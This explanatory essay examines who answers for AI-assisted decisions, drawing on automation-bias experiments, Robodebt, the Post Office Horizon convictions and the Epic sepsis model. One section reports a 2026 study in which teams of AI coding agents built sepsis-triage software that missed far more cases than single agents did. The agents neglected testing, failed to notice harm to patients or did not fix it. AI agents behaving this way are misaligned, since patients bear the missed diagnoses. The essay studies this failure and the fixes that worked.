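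Checking one AI system's output with another did not help him, because neither check involved looking up the cases. The opposing lawyers' failure to notice also shows why courts make the person who files responsible for checking, since a judge and an opponent may each assume that somebody has already done it.

A federal judge in Alabama applied the duty to three lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). One had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions, and two colleagues had put their names to the motions without checking them. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, which can discipline lawyers. She did not punish their firm, because she found it had acted reasonably to prevent such misuse.

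These rulings differ from malpractice law in two ways. A malpractice claim requires an injured patient, so a doctor who carelessly accepts an output will probably never face one if the patient is unharmed. A court can punish a lawyer for an invented citation even if her client loses nothing and her legal argument was correct, because she also owes a duty to the court. A lawyer can also find out whether a case exists by looking it up, usually within minutes. A radiologist who doubts a "no bleed" message can only look at the scan again or ask a colleague to, and either of them may still miss a thin bleed.

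A court may punish a lawyer for every invented case she cites, but it would therefore be unfair to punish a radiologist for every wrong output she accepts. A medical regulator could fairly require the radiologist to look at the scan herself before signing, and discipline her for not doing so even if the patient was not harmed. The regulator could enforce that rule only if the hospital recorded which images she opened, and it would have to consider her workload before blaming her alone.

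## Why does shared responsibility often leave no owner?

Three lawyers' names were on the motions in *Johnson v. Dunn*, and none of them had checked that the cited cases existed. Adding people to a decision can leave it without an owner in two ways.

Sometimes many people contribute to a bad result, but none of them has enough knowledge or control to deserve blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in 1980. He argued that so many officials have a part in a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems, which are built by large teams and may be supplied by several organisations.

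At other times, each person does less because others are involved, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students in separate rooms talked over an intercom and heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who believed nobody else could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

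The problem of many hands can arise even when everyone does their job conscientiously. The developer, the hospital and the radiologist could all miss the bleed because none of them had all the relevant knowledge. A hospital can reduce this problem by giving one person the evidence and power that are split among several people. That doesn't prevent diffusion of responsibility, in which a person already has both but assumes that a colleague is using them. Diffusion can occur between just two people, even if either might have been a valid owner alone.

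### The arithmetic of double checking

Organisations often add a second checker to catch what the first misses. If each checker catches a share *p* of errors and their misses are unrelated, the pair catch 1 − (1 − *p*)² of them. Two checkers who each catch 80% would then miss 20% of 20%, or 4%, and catch 96% together.

But suppose each checker relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 55% of errors. Together they miss 45% of 45%, or about 20%. The organisation is then paying two people to catch about 80% of errors, which one careful checker could do alone.

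The formula also fails when some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose that 10 errors in every 100 are undetectable, and that each checker catches 80 of the other 90. If their misses among those 90 are unrelated, both miss about one of them, so the pair catch about 89 in every 100 instead of the 96 the formula predicts, even though neither has become less careful. In the Geneva head scans, the software missed 16% of all the bleeds. If its misses had been unrelated to the residents', it would have missed about two of the 12 bleeds the residents missed. It missed six, probably because the same bleeds were hard for both.

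### When people check after someone else

Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist in Berlin, has tested whether people relax when they share a task. In her *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system alongside other tasks, either alone or with a partner. People who had a partner and expected to be evaluated only as a pair found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

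In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the human partner with a robot. They asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. About half worked alone. The rest saw boards that a robot arm had apparently already marked for defects. The marks were correct and complete for the first three quarters of the images, but in the last quarter the robot missed 5 of the 24 defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while those working after the robot found 3.3.

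Both groups spent about the same time on each board, looked at about the same area, and said they felt responsible for the task and had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students working with the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. A hospital would miss this kind of lapse if it only measured how long a radiologist had a scan open or asked her whether she had been careful.

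The robot still helped overall. It found 19 of the 24 defects in the last quarter and the students found another 3.3, so the team found about 22, assuming the students left the robot's correct marks alone. A person working alone found about 80%, or 19. But if the students working with the robot had stayed as alert as those working alone, the team would have missed 0.8 defects instead of 1.7, so their relaxation roughly doubled the number missed.

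This is one small experiment, and the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any effect would be harmful. The experiment also cannot separate diffusion of responsibility from automation bias, because only the students in the robot group saw any marks. They may have relaxed because they shared the job, or because the robot had been right 72 times in a row.

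Later results are more encouraging. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested people searching for a letter hidden in images that resembled mammograms. In one experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, and neither reduced their effort. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two people working independently, each with a 40% success rate, would together find about 64%.

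In a second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable colleague. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds versus 8.9), but they did not do significantly worse than people working alone, and pairs still found far more than individuals. An earlier study of quality checks in a simulated chemical plant had found that second checkers put in much less effort when they could see the first person's results. Those checkers were doing other tasks at the same time, and Cymek suggests that the extra workload may explain the difference.

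A hospital that wants two readings of a scan should hide the first result until the second reader has recorded her own, and should not give her so much other work that she is tempted to skim. It should also say who decides when the two readers disagree. The more independent they are, the more often they will disagree, and if nobody is assigned to decide, those cases will go unresolved.

### Teams of AI agents

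Similar behaviour appears when all the team members are AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

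By design, the agents could not both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within budget. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The budget allowed for treating at most 14, which would miss at least half the cases. The agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

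Each team had one project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues used another AI model to label the agents' transcripts. According to its labels, teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, or to attempt a fix when they did notice. Averaged over the five models, the gap was 24 points, and it fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, though the labelling model had access to each run's outcome, which may have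 influenced its labels.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap either. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, usually closed it. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification for the whole team.

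The result was less clear in a second task, a news recommender, where the gaps were between 3 and 17 points and diffusion of responsibility explained them well for only one model. All the agents were also versions of Anthropic's Claude. Still, the system was less safe when the instructions made each of eight agents fully responsible than when they gave one agent the job and the means to do it.

### Robodebt

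Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The system was far simpler than today's AI. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

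Averaging annual income across fortnights works only for people with a steady income. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights when she received benefits. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the system would assume she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those 13. She would appear to have hidden A$13,000. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, but now she would have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier.

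Several groups of people were in a position to stop the scheme.

| Who | What they could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Reject or end the scheme | An official misled those preparing the 2015 proposal to Cabinet |
| Government lawyers | Advise that averaging was unlawful | Critical advice did not stop the scheme, and some of it stayed in draft |
| Tribunal members | Cancel a debt in the case before them | They did so repeatedly, but the scheme continued |
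| Ombudsman | Investigate and criticise publicly | An official misled the 2017 investigation |

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous first-level decisions. Each decision helped one person, but nobody had to apply its reasoning to everyone else. The tribunal did not routinely publish decisions at that level, so the next person's lawyer might never learn of them.

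In his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*, the writer Dan Davies uses the term *accountability sink* for a rule book, procedure or computer system that breaks the link between the people who make decisions and the people affected by them. Complaints never reach anyone who could change the rule. A person who received a Robodebt letter could complain to frontline staff, but those staff had no authority over the averaging method.

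The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", Information Age reported. The commission made 57 recommendations, many of which would help warnings reach people who could act on them. It recommended that frontline staff have a way to report problems and that managers have to respond. It said the departments should identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials. If a department decides not to have draft legal advice finished, it should record why. The commission also wanted a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

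Diffusion of responsibility does not explain all of this. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the royal commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Neither faces prosecution over these findings, because there was not enough admissible evidence. The commission found that the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister when the scheme began, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

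Some of the people in the table therefore failed because others had deceived them, not because they assumed somebody else would act. The deception worked partly because the lawyers who could see the legal problem could not end the scheme, and the ministers who could end it depended on officials to tell them about the problem. One senior official with a duty to certify that averaging was lawful, and to suspend it if the tribunal disagreed, would have had fewer excuses. A dishonest official might have certified it anyway, but the government would have known whom to ask when the tribunal rejected the method.

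The public has paid most of the cost. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, on top of about A$112 million in 2022 and the refunded debts. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reports that the judge criticised officials as "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. The state owed the victims compensation and was able to pay it, but the payments come seven years after the scheme ended, and compensation alone gives officials no reason to listen sooner.

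### The case for sharing

Organisations often share responsibility for AI without planning to. *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a 2026 Slaw column, reports three answers that managers and lawyers keep giving when asked who is responsible for AI risk: there is a committee, the IT department has approved the tool, or staff can be trusted to use it well. The column draws on conversations rather than a survey, but its account is easy to believe. A committee may meet once a month to give advice, and IT may have checked only whether the tool is secure.

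A more serious proposal is to share responsibility deliberately. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a medical AI system depends on people who collect data, build the model and use it on patients. Each organisation has its own regulator and nobody oversees the whole chain, but the patient experiences it as a single service. The paper proposes keeping each organisation accountable for its own products and processes, while making clinicians and developers jointly accountable for the decision about the patient.

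Their main argument is that joint accountability is fairer. A person should be accountable for a decision only to the extent that she controlled and understood it, and a clinician who relies on an opaque model only partly controls and understands the decision. Holding her solely accountable invites scapegoating. Joint accountability should also give both sides a reason to share information, since each would suffer from the other's ignorance.

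Bagave and colleagues are right that no single party controls the result. In the missed bleed, it would be unfair to make the radiologist answer for a weakness that only the developer had measured. But they acknowledge that they have not tested the framework in practice, and they leave open how much accountability the parties could share. If the patient asks why he was sent home, the hospital can refer him to the developer about the software's error, the developer can refer him back to the hospital about how it used the software, and both may be telling the truth.

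One reply is that the parties can share duties as long as one of them still makes the decision and is the first to answer for it. The developer would have to disclose the tool's weaknesses, the radiologist to read the scan, and the hospital to explain the whole decision to the patient, whoever was at fault. The American Medical Association's separate duties for physicians, developers and deployers could fit this arrangement if someone also had to answer first.

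Compensation law already works in a similar way in many places. When several parties are jointly liable for the same harm, the injured person can often recover the full amount from any one of them without working out each party's share. The party that pays can then pursue the others for their shares. *Aligning AI Teams* also offers some support, since the best results came from giving everyone the safety specification and one agent the final responsibility. However, a team of coding agents is very different from a hospital.

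The party who answers first for an AI output may become the scapegoat that Bagave and colleagues want to avoid, particularly if that party is a junior doctor. The hospital is a better choice because it can stop using the tool and can require the developer by contract to hand over error records.

The other weakness is the requirement that one party decides, because some decisions should be made jointly. A surgeon, an oncologist and a radiologist may plan a cancer treatment together because none of them knows enough to do it alone. A hospital and a developer might agree to run a bleed detector only while both consider it safe. Neither arrangement needs a single decider, but each needs a rule for disagreement. If the developer thinks the detector is safe and the hospital does not, the detector stays off. If the three doctors cannot agree, the hospital must have settled beforehand whether a senior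 colleague chooses or the patient hears the options.

The requirement to answer first should stay. In the cancer case, the hospital could own the joint plan and name the oncologist to explain it. She could bring in the surgeon when the patient asks about the operation, but she could not leave the patient to find the surgeon himself.

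## Why can trust or a record of correct outputs not stand in for an owner?

A hospital that names an oncologist to explain a treatment plan has at least decided who answers for it. Many organisations rely on an AI system without deciding who answers for its outputs. If asked why, they might say they bought it from a reputable company, a regulator cleared it, everyone else uses it, or nobody has complained. This is *implied trust*, meaning reliance that nobody stated or justified and that people infer from something else.

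Each of these answers is weaker than it sounds. The buyer may have chosen the system for its price. Clearance covers only the intended use, which for some bleed detectors excludes ruling out a bleed. Common use is good evidence only if some of the users tested the system, and each may have relied on the others to do so. Patients may have stayed silent because they never learned that software was involved.

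A hospital could instead write down that it uses version 3 of a detector to decide which scans to read first, but not to clear patients, because the detector missed 9 of 150 bleeds in the hospital's own test. It could also record that the head of radiology made this decision and will review it in June. She may be wrong, but a patient or colleague knows whose decision it was and can dispute the test or the use she allows.

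### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English criminal courts trust computers by default, presuming that they were working correctly. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts this simply as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, whoever relies on its output must prove that it was working.

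The Post Office scandal showed how hard it can be to get that far. From about 2000, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches under contract had to cover any shortfall, but Horizon could report shortfalls that did not exist. One fault came to light in 2015, when a sub-postmaster moving £8,000 in cash pressed a key several times because the screen seemed to have frozen. Horizon recorded four transfers, totalling £32,000, which left £24,000 apparently missing.

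The Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters over apparent shortfalls shown by Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them. To challenge Horizon, a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to disclose problems it knew about in Horizon. Proper disclosure might have prevented many of the convictions, even with the legal presumption that computers work correctly. But a defendant who doesn't know what records exist can't easily ask for them, and the presumption gave the Post Office little reason to look.

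The convictions also made Horizon look more reliable. When Horizon showed a £10,000 shortfall that didn't exist and a court convicted the sub-postmaster of taking the money, the Post Office could count the error as a theft that Horizon had detected.

Until 2000 the law was stricter. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's output to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission. But section 69 was less demanding in practice than on paper. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, although she was not a computer expert. Requiring someone to vouch for a computer achieves little if that person has no way of knowing whether it is wrong.

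Attempts to change the presumption have been slow. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, describes proposals that a group of experts sent to the Ministry of Justice that November. The ministry issued a call for evidence in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti and three other peers proposed bringing section 69 back. She argued that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

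The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, agreed that the presumption could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she objected that section 69 would now cover text messages, medical records and printouts from the driver licensing agency, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She saw "a very different case" for a rule limited to convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's record of her speeches.

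In March, Chakrabarti proposed a narrower amendment. It would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This seems to meet most of the minister's objection, since undisputed text messages would still have been admitted. Parallel Parliament also records Lord Arbuthnot describing a letter in which the minister said that German courts require systems to meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output. Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal justice in Germany still functioned. But he understood that the minister preferred to change the rules of court. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law in May.

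The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, has discussed the problem. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The drafts would encourage compliance with conditions that the law already sets for computer hearsay evidence. Members were wary of having to prove in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not change the part on hearsay.

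The presumption therefore survived the year's main attempt to remove it. It is part of the common law, so new rules of court would probably not abolish it either. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record the committee's view that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that.

### Following a wrong suggestion

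Even without a legal presumption, people who review a computer's output tend to believe it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this automation bias in 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

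*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist would typically have rated two correctly and a very experienced one five or six. These figures don't apply directly to a hospital. Users would soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time, but they might find it harder to notice the errors of one that was wrong 1% of the time.

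Later experiments found similar effects, though not in everyone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who looked for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the images unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. So few readings are weak evidence that experience fully protects readers, and in the mammography study it clearly did not.

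A false alarm at least points the reader to something she can check. The missed bleed is more like a cancer that the AI overlooks on a mammogram. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked less at the cancers. By contrast, the students who checked circuit boards after a robot seem to have looked at the boards without noticing the defects.

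Software can also make a reviewer more confident without making her more careful. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents to reassess mammograms after seeing AI output and to explain any changes. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A patient who hears that both the doctor and the software were sure may mistake this for two independent opinions.

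### The record that reviewers create

Automation bias also distorts the record that organisations use to justify their trust. Suppose a hospital's software makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and reviewers accept 80% of those errors and correct the other four. The software's recorded accuracy would be 99.6%, but its actual accuracy would be 98%. If the reviewers became more trusting and corrected only one error, the recorded accuracy would rise to 99.9% although the software had not changed. Reviews as short as Cigna's could produce an almost perfect record of agreement for almost any software.

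A useful record has to compare outputs with something that doesn't depend on them, such as the patient's later diagnosis or a reading by someone who never saw the output. These comparisons are expensive, which is one reason such records tend to be short.

Even a good record leaves considerable uncertainty. Suppose experts independently check 1,000 outputs and find no errors. If the software's true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 correct outputs in a row would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%, and a higher error rate would make that chance even smaller. Statisticians therefore treat 0.3% as the upper limit, with 95% confidence. When there are no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate limit, in this case 3/1,000.

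An error rate of 0.3% would produce 150 errors in 50,000 cases. The true rate may be much lower, and the most likely number of errors could even be close to zero, but the record cannot rule out 150.

The uncertainty is much greater for rare types of case. If only 20 of the 1,000 scans showed thin subdural bleeds and the software got all 20 right, the upper limit on its miss rate for those bleeds would be about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). If the next 50,000 scans had the same proportion of these bleeds, there would be 1,000 of them, and the software could miss about 140 without contradicting its perfect record. To bring the limit down to 0.3%, the hospital would need to check 1,000 of these bleeds without finding a miss, which would mean checking 50,000 scans.

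A hospital can do this faster by collecting archived scans of the rare type instead of waiting for new ones. But someone first has to realise that the type matters, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show that.

### When the patients change

These limits also depend on future cases resembling past ones. The Epic Sepsis Model shows how badly that assumption can fail. Epic, an American company that supplies hospitals with electronic records, built the model to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The company used records of about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

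Wong and colleagues independently tested the sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays. At the alert threshold used there, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

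Epic reported an *area under the curve* of between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Wong and colleagues found 0.63. Part of the difference probably comes from how each side defined sepsis and when it counted a prediction as early enough. A hospital that read only the company's figure would not have known that the definition mattered.

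Conditions can change within a single hospital too. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because covid had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alerts. Staff could not have learned from the model's earlier record that the record no longer applied, but the hospital had a committee that governed its clinical AI and had the authority to act.

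Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The new version relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. That reliance had been a serious weakness, because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a later warning adds little. The revision was sensible, but because the new version had different inputs and local training, a hospital could not judge it by the first version's record, good or bad. The hospital would have to test the new version, and test again after each later revision.

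*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the Epic model among several cases that illustrate an "accountability vacuum", where responsibility for validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system is unclear or not carried out in practice. The model's use by hundreds of hospitals does not show that anybody had done this work, because each hospital could have assumed that Epic or another hospital had.

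### Why reliable software gets less checking

A good record can also weaken the checks that would reveal when it no longer applies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Those with the constant system caught about a third of its failures, while those with the changing one caught about four fifths.

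The effect disappeared when participants had only the gauges to watch. This drop in monitoring, which researchers call *complacency*, therefore seems to depend on having other work to do, as nearly every radiologist and loan officer does. When a system has been right hundreds of times, it is usually reasonable to give one's limited attention to something else, so complacency is not quite laziness. The mistake becomes apparent only in the rare case when the system fails.

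Better software can make patients safer even if the person reviewing its output becomes complacent. If software makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches half, 10 reach patients. If an improved version makes 5 errors and the reviewer, now less alert, catches only one in ten, an average of 4.5 reach patients. But an organisation that still describes her as a safeguard would be greatly overstating her value, because she now misses almost all of the software's errors. Inserting known errors into her work would show how much checking she still does, and might keep her more alert.

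### What a perfect record leaves out

All of these are problems with the evidence, and better evidence could reduce them. An organisation might test its software on 100,000 independent cases, examine every rare type, and repeat the test each month. It would then have excellent evidence of how often the software was likely to be wrong, but the software's outputs would still have no owner, because estimating error is not one of the three things an owner has to do.

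A patient who asks why the hospital sent him home wants to know what the scan showed and what the doctor concluded from it. Telling him that the software is right 99.9% of the time explains why the hospital relies on the software. Every patient would get the same answer, including those the software got wrong, so the answer cannot explain why he was sent home.

A record of correct outputs also doesn't fix mistakes. If the plasterer's credit report lists another man's debt, LoanScore's accuracy over the past year does not remove it. Somebody with the power to approve the loan has to look at his proof. Compensation and penalties also require a person or company with money or a licence to lose, which a record cannot replace.

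An organisation could automate some of this with a system that generates reasons, reopens a case when the applicant sends new documents, and pays a fixed sum for each confirmed error. That could be better than what many people get now. But a person or organisation would still have to decide what counts as a confirmed error, set the sum, and supply the money. An applicant who thinks the sum is too low, or that the generated reasons are false, needs to be able to reach that person or organisation.

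### When the software is better than the reviewer

If software is more accurate than the people who check it, insisting on a human owner may seem to make decisions worse. Berz cites results Microsoft published in 2025, in which a diagnostic system solved up to 85% of a set of case studies and experienced doctors solved less than a quarter as many. The cases were unusually difficult, and the doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books. Still, a patient with a similarly difficult case would have good reason to prefer the software.

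Keeping a person in charge of each case does not reliably help either. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. That difference is modest but would matter over thousands of decisions.

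People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one of the experiments, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. The people who knew more about the birds were presumably also better at telling when to ignore the AI.

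This is strong evidence against giving a reviewer the last word just so that someone has it. But most of the experiments measured accuracy or something similar, and did not test whether anyone could explain or correct a decision. The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could tell afterwards whether people or the AI had done better. A hospital has to find out which does better for its own patients, and for each type of case, before it decides which to follow.

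The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening shows how an organisation can rely on software without leaving every case to it. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. In results published in 2025, AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Results from 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings, when missed cancers would tend to show up.

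The trial tested whether the software could decide which women needed a second reader, not whether radiologists could be left out altogether. The researchers chose the rule, compared it with the old one, and followed the women long enough to see whether it had harmed them. A screening programme that adopted the rule could explain to a woman why it used the rule, and could change it if later results were worse.

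### Owning the choice to defer

Deferring to accurate software may be right, but someone must own the choice to defer. Accuracy alone usually doesn't settle that choice, because some errors do more harm than others.

Suppose a bleed detector checks 10,000 scans, of which 500 show bleeding. At one threshold it misses 25 bleeds and raises 200 false alarms, for 225 errors. At a more sensitive threshold it misses 10 bleeds and raises 900 false alarms, for 910 errors. The first setting is far more accurate, but the second finds 15 more bleeds in exchange for 700 more unnecessary checks. A hospital with enough radiologists might reasonably prefer the less accurate setting. Someone has to decide how many unnecessary checks one more detected bleed is worth, and that depends on staffing and how much a missed bleed harms a patient, as well as on the software.

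An owner also cannot adequately answer every complaint by repeating that the software is better on average. Doctors' deference to clinical guidelines is a useful comparison. Berz notes that an English doctor who follows guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) ordinarily has strong evidence that she acted reasonably, unless the guidance is demonstrably flawed. NICE publishes its reasons and can revise its guidance, so a critic can dispute a recommendation with the body that made it. The doctor still has to decide whether the guidance fits her patient. An organisation that defers to software should be at least as open about what it relies on and why, and should provide for people whose cases do not fit.

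A reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the software to correct one of its decisions. Lorna Pike, the bank's appeals officer, might be worse than LoanScore at predicting which of 1,000 applicants will repay, but she could see from the plasterer's documents that the car finance was not his, a fact the software lacked. The argument for deferring to the software is strongest when the reviewer has the same information, and much weaker when the person affected can supply something new.

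A hospital might therefore find that its radiologists do more harm than good when they overrule a detector based on the image alone, and tell them to stop. It could still let them act on information the detector doesn't have, such as a patient becoming drowsy since the scan. If the hospital's evidence is good, this policy could save lives. But the hospital would then own the result of each scan where it had barred the radiologist from overruling the detector, and it should not ask her to sign the report as if the finding were hers.

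## Does naming an owner improve decisions, or only supply someone to blame?

If a hospital has a radiologist sign the report but forbids her to overrule its software, it gains someone to blame without improving care. If she is allowed to overrule the software, naming her as the owner might also make her more careful. Psychologists have tested a similar idea by comparing people who expect to answer for how they use an automated system with people who don't.

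### Accountable for what?

The psychologist Linda Skitka first measured how badly people monitor an automated aid. *Automation*, her report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target with a joystick in a simulated flight while watching a map and some gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was sometimes wrong but the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. At six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.9 times on average. They still handled more events correctly overall (89 versus 84), so removing the aid would have made their overall performance worse.

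Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, used a similar task to test whether accountability helped. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance, and varied which part of it. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Having to answer for something else, such as response speed, did not have this effect. An insurer that judges reviewers by how many files they close therefore makes them accountable, but probably not in a way that helps claimants.

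Just telling people that they are responsible seems to do less. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants select job applicants using an imperfect AI dashboard. One group read only general information about the system, another read that it could make errors, and a third read that they were responsible for the decision. The group told about errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly than the group given only general information, but the group told about their responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

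The two results are compatible if people are careful because they expect to explain themselves to someone. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to someone who is well informed, who cares about accuracy and how they reached their judgement, and whose own view they do not know. If they know that person's view, they tend to adopt it. A claims reviewer whose manager is proud of the new software might therefore follow it more closely because she has to answer to him.

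It also matters whether the audience judges people by their reasoning or by their results. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, people judged by results did better, and their lead grew over time. But forecasters find out whether they were right, whereas a radiologist may never learn of a bleed she missed. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that rewards can also backfire. Among 180 people who made decisions with AI advice, incentives that varied reduced overreliance on the AI and improved the joint results, but fixed incentives led people to pursue the reward at the expense of the decision.

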